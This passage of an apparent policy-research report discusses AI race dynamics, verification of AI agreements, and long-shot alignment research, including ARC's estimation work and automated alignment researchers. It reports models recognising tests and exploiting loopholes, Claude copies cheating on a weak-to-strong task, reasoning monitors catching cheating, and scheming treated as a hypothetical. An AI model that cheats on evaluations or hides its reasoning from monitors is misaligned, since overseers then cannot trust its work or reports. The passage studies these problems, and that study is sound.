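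*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove people to make unsafe choices in a game about AI development. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody could plan for the last one. The researchers varied how large the risk could become, to compare its influence with that of the players' attitudes to risk and their positions in the race. The size of the effect may not carry over to companies, but the result suggests that an agreement is most fragile when one side thinks it is losing.

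### Four attempts at cooperation

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side asked the other to restrain itself alone for a while, and neither had a way to make that safe. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

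At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep research on its missile shield, which its supporters considered defensive, in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. But each leader learned how far the other would go, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of shorter-range missiles and allowed each country to inspect the other's bases.

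The 1963 Partial Test Ban succeeded by covering only what its parties could check from a distance. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout that other countries could detect. An underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. The treaty left out underground tests. In 1959, four years before the treaty, the American government had begun funding Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests.

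Cheaper substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol, and it had several features that the nuclear agreements lacked. It restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out less profitable, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to switch. It has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

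Two of these four attempts succeeded, but that is very weak evidence about the chance of an AI agreement. Even if someone had picked the four at random from similar cases, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. They are also famous cases, so survivorship bias is likely. The reasons for the results are more useful than the rate. Both successes required something limited that others could detect, while Baruch's plan and the Reykjavik proposal would have changed the whole military balance at once.

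### Verifying what a data centre is doing

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also suggested that they would support managing the pace.

Such statements shouldn't change a rival's expectations much. In the stag hunt, even a developer that plans to race prefers its rival to show restraint, because the developer then gets 6 instead of 4. It therefore has a reason to praise restraint whatever it intends to do, so rivals need evidence that would be hard to fake.

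Training a leading AI model takes many specialised chips, so computing power is the obvious thing to check. IFP describes four ways to check it. Meters could record a data centre's power use and other signals of what kind of work its chips are doing. Secure mechanisms inside the chips could confirm how their owner was using them. Inspectors could re-run a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match what the operator reported. And an AI system that both sides trust could examine confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

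Checking a small sample can be effective. If an operator has lied about 1% of its jobs, and re-running a job always exposes a lie, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one lie. The last method also suits the race model unusually well, because a rival could use it to check compliance without learning about progress.

The methods for verifying an agreement are not ready. IFP says that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. A reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" AI development could then mean pausing it, since nobody could check a narrower limit.

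Under one proposal, the US government's AI testing centre and companies would together lead an AI Verification Consortium. The consortium would set goals, pay research teams, and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also lend hardware to researchers, since one rack of advanced equipment can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. Teams would sign mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, then compete for prizes by cheating without getting caught or proving that another team had cheated.

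This project is promising by the earlier tests for long shots. It is neglected, it tries to bring about a condition for success instead of assuming it, and the tools would have other uses even without a treaty. For example, IFP suggests that companies could prove to each other that they weren't training models on dangerous virology data. The main doubt is whether there is enough time. Project Vela had four years before the test ban, and nobody knows whether AI verification will have that long.

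### What rivals agreed to in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with the White House in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

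The accord gained deadlines in December, after the administration's AI task force met the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

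If all six companies pay for similar precautions, none falls behind the other five by doing so. But audits and board reviews don't by themselves limit how fast anyone develops AI, and no Chinese company signed. An audit builds trust between rivals only if they learn what the auditor found and believe it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable because a company that can pick its own auditor may pick a lenient one.

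The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limits. In late September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

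A warning channel could be useful even between bitter rivals, because neither gains if the other mistakes an AI accident for an attack. But someone has to be there to answer the warnings. Two days before the U.S. and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

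At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side gives up much by promising this, since military leaders rarely want to lose control of their forces. Nobody has explained how either side would check that the other was keeping the promise.

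The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told reporters that America's technological lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would strain relations. The experiment's result suggests they could also do harm by putting a country further behind, which may lead it to take more risks. But a large lead lets the leader be more careful, which is the main source of safety in the race model. Export controls could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the leader uses its lead to improve safety.

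Companies have cooperated most easily where they had little to lose. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models to look for problems their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). In August 2026, they and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They called for collective action to protect services such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

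The two companies went further on 5 December in a joint statement about the cryptographic weaknesses they had privately reported to the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and expect to move their own systems to safer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

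This is real restraint by direct competitors, but it was a fairly easy case. A company that published a method for breaking the internet's encryption would gain little and would probably be among the victims. The statement argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and it didn't announce a pause. Developers reason this way when they think others are very unlikely to show restraint, and that reasoning will be much harder to overcome when restraint means giving up a more powerful model.

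### Cheating, power and false comfort

Countries have secretly broken arms agreements on a large scale. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972, then built a hidden weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. AI training leaves more traces than a laboratory does because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but even perfect meters can't measure an undeclared data centre. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

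In the prisoner's dilemma example, a 25% chance of detection was enough to make cheating a bad bet. But cheating has to take long enough for somebody to notice. If each month of a secret project carries a 20% chance of discovery, a six-month project has a 74% chance of being discovered, while a one-month project stays below the 25% threshold. Better algorithms could shorten a six-month project to one month. An agreement that works now may therefore need tighter limits later, and it may not work at all if a short secret lead is enough to win permanently.

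An agreement could also put too much power in a few hands. Established companies might use safety rules to keep out competitors, and a body that can inspect every data centre could abuse what it learns. In the race model, having fewer teams is safer, which makes this concentration harder to avoid. To limit the danger, IFP opposes any new regulator that people could easily misuse and any rule that puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Verification tools that reveal only whether somebody has broken a specific rule would help too. But an unrestrained race could also leave the winner with enormous power and subject to no inspections, so the risk of concentrated power is a good reason to reject a badly designed agreement but not a reason to race.

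The Partial Test Ban shows how an agreement can make people complacent. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Much of the public pressure faded once the fallout was gone. Something similar could happen if people hear that AI companies have auditors and that Washington and Beijing have a warning channel, and conclude that somebody has dealt with the problem.

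A limited agreement can still be better than none. The 1963 test ban treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, itself a danger. But it only stated an intention to end all tests. Negotiators didn't finish a treaty to do that until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force. To guard against complacency, negotiators can write down in advance what would trigger the next step. IFP recommends that the US government and companies agree on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and on what they would do if somebody crossed one.

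## Can an alignment breakthrough be cultivated?

An alignment breakthrough would need two parts. One is a training method that gives an AI system the intended goals even when the system is more capable than its overseers. The other is a way to check that the method has worked before anyone depends on the system. Suppose ten methods all pass the usual tests, but only one works on a superhuman system. A developer who can't tell them apart has a 10% chance of picking the right one, so inventing a working method isn't much use without the check. A check alone would still be valuable, because the developer would know when to stop.

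The usual tests are getting less informative. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that people may struggle to verify that oversight.

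Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) and returned to lead it in 2026, thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He expects many of them to fail together. If very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training, then every method that relies on adjusting that set-up fails. If people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, most monitoring fails too. Independent long shots are worth more than ones that share an assumption, so a project built on a different idea is worth more than its own chance of success suggests.

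### Mathematical guarantees

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme of this kind, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from 2024, was to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper". People would write a mathematical model of the system the AI would control, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI would then propose a controller and a proof that it met the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and nobody would use the controller unless the proof passed.

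Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its target every second. The square of the deviation then falls by three quarters every second, so the deviation can't grow. For a real grid, finding a quantity that always falls like this may take a lot of computing. But once an AI has proposed one, a simple program can check the proof that it always falls and reject the proof if it's wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI.

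People do have to trust the model and the specification. If the model of a grid leaves out faulty sensors, a proof based on it guarantees nothing when a sensor fails. For a general-purpose assistant, somebody would have to model the people it talks to and define harm mathematically, and nobody knows how to do either.

The programme has since moved away from the gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, cancelled a competition to build specialised AI for the task because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. In May 2026, his successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA now concentrates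 on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on provably secure software and hardware. A good precedent is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including when it was running on a helicopter.

This was a sensible change, but it shifted most of the programme to defensive technology. A verified firewall limits what a misaligned AI can break into but doesn't change the AI's goals. Ammann still lists it as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

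### Calculating what a network will do

ARC wants to calculate how often a network would fail catastrophically instead of waiting for it to happen. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might never fail in testing.

A single artificial neuron shows how a calculation can replace testing. A common kind passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs 0. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs gives its average output with a typical error of about 0.006. Calculus gives the exact average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

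In a network with many layers, the signals soon stop following a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by carrying a summary of the signals from layer to layer. The summary contains each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together, and corrections of increasingly high order for the departure from a bell curve. They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with *n* neurons per layer, a method of this kind needs about *n* times less computation than random testing when *n* is large and the required accuracy is high. The proof covers only neurons with polynomial responses, unlike the neuron described above, but the experiments used neurons like that one. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat random testing by a factor of over 100 in some cases, and the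 advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer.

The error may grow as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)*ᴷ*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the network's width and *K* is the highest order of correction. With *K* = 3, going from four layers to 16 at the same width makes that limit 64 times as large. A bigger problem is that these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the methods, describes handling trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

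Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out how the method might eventually produce an aligned system:

1. Watch a model during training and record each new structure as it forms.
2. Use the record to improve the estimate of how the model behaves.
3. Estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe on realistic inputs.
4. Train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

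ARC wants to watch the training because a finished network's weights alone may not be enough, in the worst case, to work out what it does. The researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the second step, and have spent little time recently on what behaviour to reward.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than a 50% chance. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If success would halve the risk and the work had no other benefits, that reduction would mean the work raises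 the chance of success by four percentage points.

Christiano runs ARC and was recruiting when he gave these figures, so they are probably generous. But ARC does well on the earlier test for long shots. It is working on the hard case, and Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Taking trained networks apart

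Ambitious interpretability starts from trained networks. According to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, the aim is to split a model into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and confirm the description by intervening on the components. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how a model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

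That is real understanding of a small piece of a model. The same researchers reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is far from a safety check, since dangerous behaviour could occur on the prompts they couldn't explain.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less ambitious. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the team's negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for turning a network's activity into a list of recognisable features. The tool performed worse than hoped on practical tasks, so the team made it a lower priority and later proposed a more "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. This may well produce more useful results per researcher, but it leaves fewer people working on complete explanations. In 2026, Christiano still described leading models as black boxes, and said nobody could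 predict their success rate on a set of maths problems without running them.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that would try to get AI to make the breakthrough. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), they planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

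OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar work, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

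Even as written, the promise was weaker than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, that share would be 2% of the final total. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the team was getting the promised computing power.

The failure provides very little evidence about whether the plan could have worked, because the team didn't last long enough to try it. It is more useful as evidence about where to base research that is unlikely to succeed. Inside a company, safety research competes with products for the same chips, and managers can postpone it whenever a release is due. A funder or regulator who wants such a promise to be kept should ask for a delivery schedule and for an outsider to have access to the records.

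OpenAI has kept a version of the goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its target of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after Superalignment's deadline. This researcher would work on making AI more capable as well as on aligning it, so nothing in the new goal is reserved for safety. OpenAI says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

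### What automated researchers have done so far

Superalignment's best-known experiment used a weak AI model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The experiment measured success by how much of the performance gap between the two models the training closed. At 0%, the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and at 100%, it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

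Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes giving this problem to nine copies of Claude in the spring. Two human researchers had spent seven days on it and closed 23% of the gap. The nine copies closed 97% after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The winning method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which the copies had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some copies also cheated. One ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each maths problem, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified these entries. The copies did much worse when they all started from the same place, because they quickly settled on similar ideas. Nine copies of one model will therefore try a narrower range of ideas than nine researchers would, unless somebody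 sends them in different directions.

A larger study followed in August. According to Anthropic, Claude looked for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. For deception it averaged 85%, against 20% for experienced human researchers. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals. Claude's fixes carried over to tests it hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

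One result comes close to what Superalignment wanted. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Judging by these tests, a weaker model can already do much of the routine work of aligning a stronger one.

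*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full report, acknowledges that the tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Nobody checked whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks, and the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Claude mostly refined published ideas, and 98% of its proposals on sycophancy used the same known technique. This is very useful research assistance, but it shows little sign of the new idea that a breakthrough would probably need.

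### Why alignment is harder to check than a proof

In 2026 AI solved several famous problems in mathematics, some of which had been open for decades. This success may not carry over to alignment, where wrong answers can do harm and mistakes can be harder to find. In mathematics, an AI can safely try thousands of approaches while a proof checker rejects the failures. For example, the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was extremely hard to find but is very quick to verify.

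*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is good. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as spotting a bus in a photograph. Alignment is difficult because it has many fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

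Researchers can't safely put a superhuman system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in experiments, and then judge how relevant the results are to that situation.

Another is adding up the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Ten papers report tests of it, each with an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent and all ten find nothing wrong, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case a scheming system would look exactly like a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, even though nobody made a mistake in any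 of the papers.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make this worse, even if the AI isn't hostile. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can read carefully. In science, later experiments normally expose shared mistakes, but here that experiment could be the release of a dangerous system.

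I would not conclude from this that AI's success in mathematics is irrelevant. 

It should help a great deal with any part of alignment that people can turn into a crisp problem, and several parts look suitable:

- ARC's estimates are checkable on small networks, because anyone can compare them with the result of an enormous number of random tests. ARC already uses AI heavily in its technical work and is hiring someone to automate more of it.
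- Proofs that software meets a specification are checkable by design, which is why Dalrymple thought they would be much harder for an AI to game than ordinary tests.
- Researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models made for this purpose.
- Non-experts can use AI to judge work that experts are able to mark, which tests whether a method of oversight helps people evaluate things beyond their own ability. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this, along with asking AI to predict the results of finished studies it hasn't seen.

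Each of these leaves a fuzzy question for someone to decide, such as whether the specification describes what people want, or whether a planted behaviour resembles one that arises on its own. But if AI can do the crisp work cheaply, human researchers can spend most of their time on those questions. The best long shots to fund now may be attempts to restate a piece of the alignment problem so that a machine can check the answer.

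### A useful accident

One of the most helpful developments in AI safety was unplanned. Developers trained models to write out their reasoning step by step because this improved the models' answers. The steps were in ordinary language, so overseers could read them and sometimes found statements that the model was about to cheat.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from rival companies and outside institutes asked developers to preserve this property. They warned that new training methods or designs could easily remove it, and recommended that developers measure it and consider it when deciding how to build and train their models.

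It was still useful a year later. In the August study, Anthropic had a model read about 1,600 records of Claude's research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because this version of Claude still tended to show bad intentions in its reasoning. If that was wrong and only half of the attempts were visible, another 39 would have gone unnoticed.

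By late 2026 the property had weakened. Models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one reason the AI Security Institute warned that misbehaviour is getting harder to catch.

No funder could have chosen readable reasoning as a project in 2018, which supports Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for surprises without counting on a particular one. Being ready still took ordinary work: people had to notice that the reasoning was informative, test how far to trust it, and persuade competing companies that it was worth keeping. They did the noticing and testing fairly well. Persuading companies is another cooperation problem, because keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean giving up a more efficient design.

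### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful or profitable, leaving less time to solve the remaining problems. The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a first step towards aligning more advanced systems. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The technique also helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT set off a rush of investment. Critics concluded that a safety project had sped up the race to develop AI.

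Christiano replied in January 2023 that the effect on the pace of AI was small. Simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would soon have adopted human feedback because it was an obvious thing to try. Safety researchers were also a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He added that withholding the technique might only have hidden how capable models already were, leading to a more sudden jump later. Safety researchers also needed the basic method to study its failures, such as models that learn to please their judges.

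His point that companies would have adopted it anyway is strong, but "before long" could mean a year or two, and there is no way to test the claim. He was also defending his own work. His reply is least convincing on investment, because a modest improvement in usefulness can have a large effect if it makes a product popular.

An alignment project that speeds up dangerous AI can still be worthwhile if the speedup is small enough. Suppose a project lowers the risk of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 points. The project still lowers the risk overall if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than two and a half months. Most small teams can easily meet that condition.

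This condition is harder to meet for automated alignment research, because the skills involved overlap with dangerous ones. Forethought's proposal for AI tools has the same problem, and so do even proof-checking tools. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use ARIA's tools to train their next models, which would make the models better at proofs and the tools more valuable. But this training might also make the models better at reasoning in general. ARC's work seems less worrying for now, although its methods can already train some very simple networks.

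### Smarter researchers

Some people who think alignment is too hard for today's researchers hope to produce more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky has suggested enhancing human intelligence, probably through genetics, during a long halt to AI development.

Present methods of genetic enhancement would raise intelligence very little. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would give a child only about 2.5 more IQ points than choosing an average embryo. Editing many genes at once might do much more, but nobody has shown that it is safe, and the children would bear the risks without having consented. Enhanced people might also choose to build more powerful AI instead of aligning it.

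Time is the main obstacle. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2053. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is still absent by then, and that enhanced researchers would in that case raise the chance of solving alignment by five percentage points. The programme would then raise the overall chance by half a percentage point, before subtracting any harm. A treaty that doubled the chance of that delay would double the programme's value. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, the programme would be worth nothing.

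## How well can anyone predict where good surprises will come from?

People can forecast steady trends with a known margin of error, but they have done badly at forecasting discoveries, sometimes only weeks before they happened. A funder who wants to cultivate breakthroughs but can't predict them has to spread money across projects or keep some back, rather than put it all behind the ones that will succeed.

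### What forecasters expected in 2022

Clancy estimated the danger from engineered viruses using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on a relevant subject. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the chances they assigned to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

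| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four results happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so it is fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all of them, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

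Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about clean technology by expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecast was 32 times too high among superforecasters and 60 times too high among experts.

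In this sample, the forecasters were too pessimistic about software and too optimistic about heavy equipment. The contrast resembles the difference between sending out a patch and installing air filters. But the sample covers only two fields, and the organisers chose which technologies to ask about, so it can't establish a general rule. A surprisingly high score on a mathematics test also isn't clearly good, since the same skill can speed up alignment research or the development of more dangerous systems.

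Across the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That sort of accuracy doesn't help find breakthroughs. If three out of 100 possible breakthroughs happen, someone who always answers "no" will be right 97% of the time and miss all three.

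The tournament was also meant to show whose views on long-term risk to trust. It couldn't, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how much existential risk they expected. Clancy's conclusion depended on whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about extinction, and the results so far don't favour either group.

### The mathematics of 2026

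Forecasters have had more practice since 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. In August and September 2025 the panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports wide disagreement about the 2030 figure, which a quarter of the experts put at 50% or more and another quarter put at 10% or less.

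In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof by the next day.

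Forecasters who gave low odds for 2027 will probably still be right, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters, because he took seriously a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away. The panel's 10% for 2027 is therefore a poor guide for funders to how soon a problem might be solved, since it mostly reflects the prize's rules.

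Forecasts without that complication did badly too. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050, as Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Even Claude put the chance that this kind of effort would succeed within 40 days at 0.05%.

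Mowshowitz (2026) collected several of these forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He points out that the Metaculus figure is slightly unfair, because many people don't keep their predictions up to date. He also thinks forecasters then overreacted. Within a week, a betting market went from 5% to over 50% on somebody settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028.

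Forecasts of AI progress aren't always this bad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from the start of 2025, in which 421 people predicted that year's results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were almost as close on a test of machine-learning research. Forecasters could extrapolate from earlier scores on both tests, but they had no such record for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

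Even trends can speed up while a survey is still open. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person takes. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

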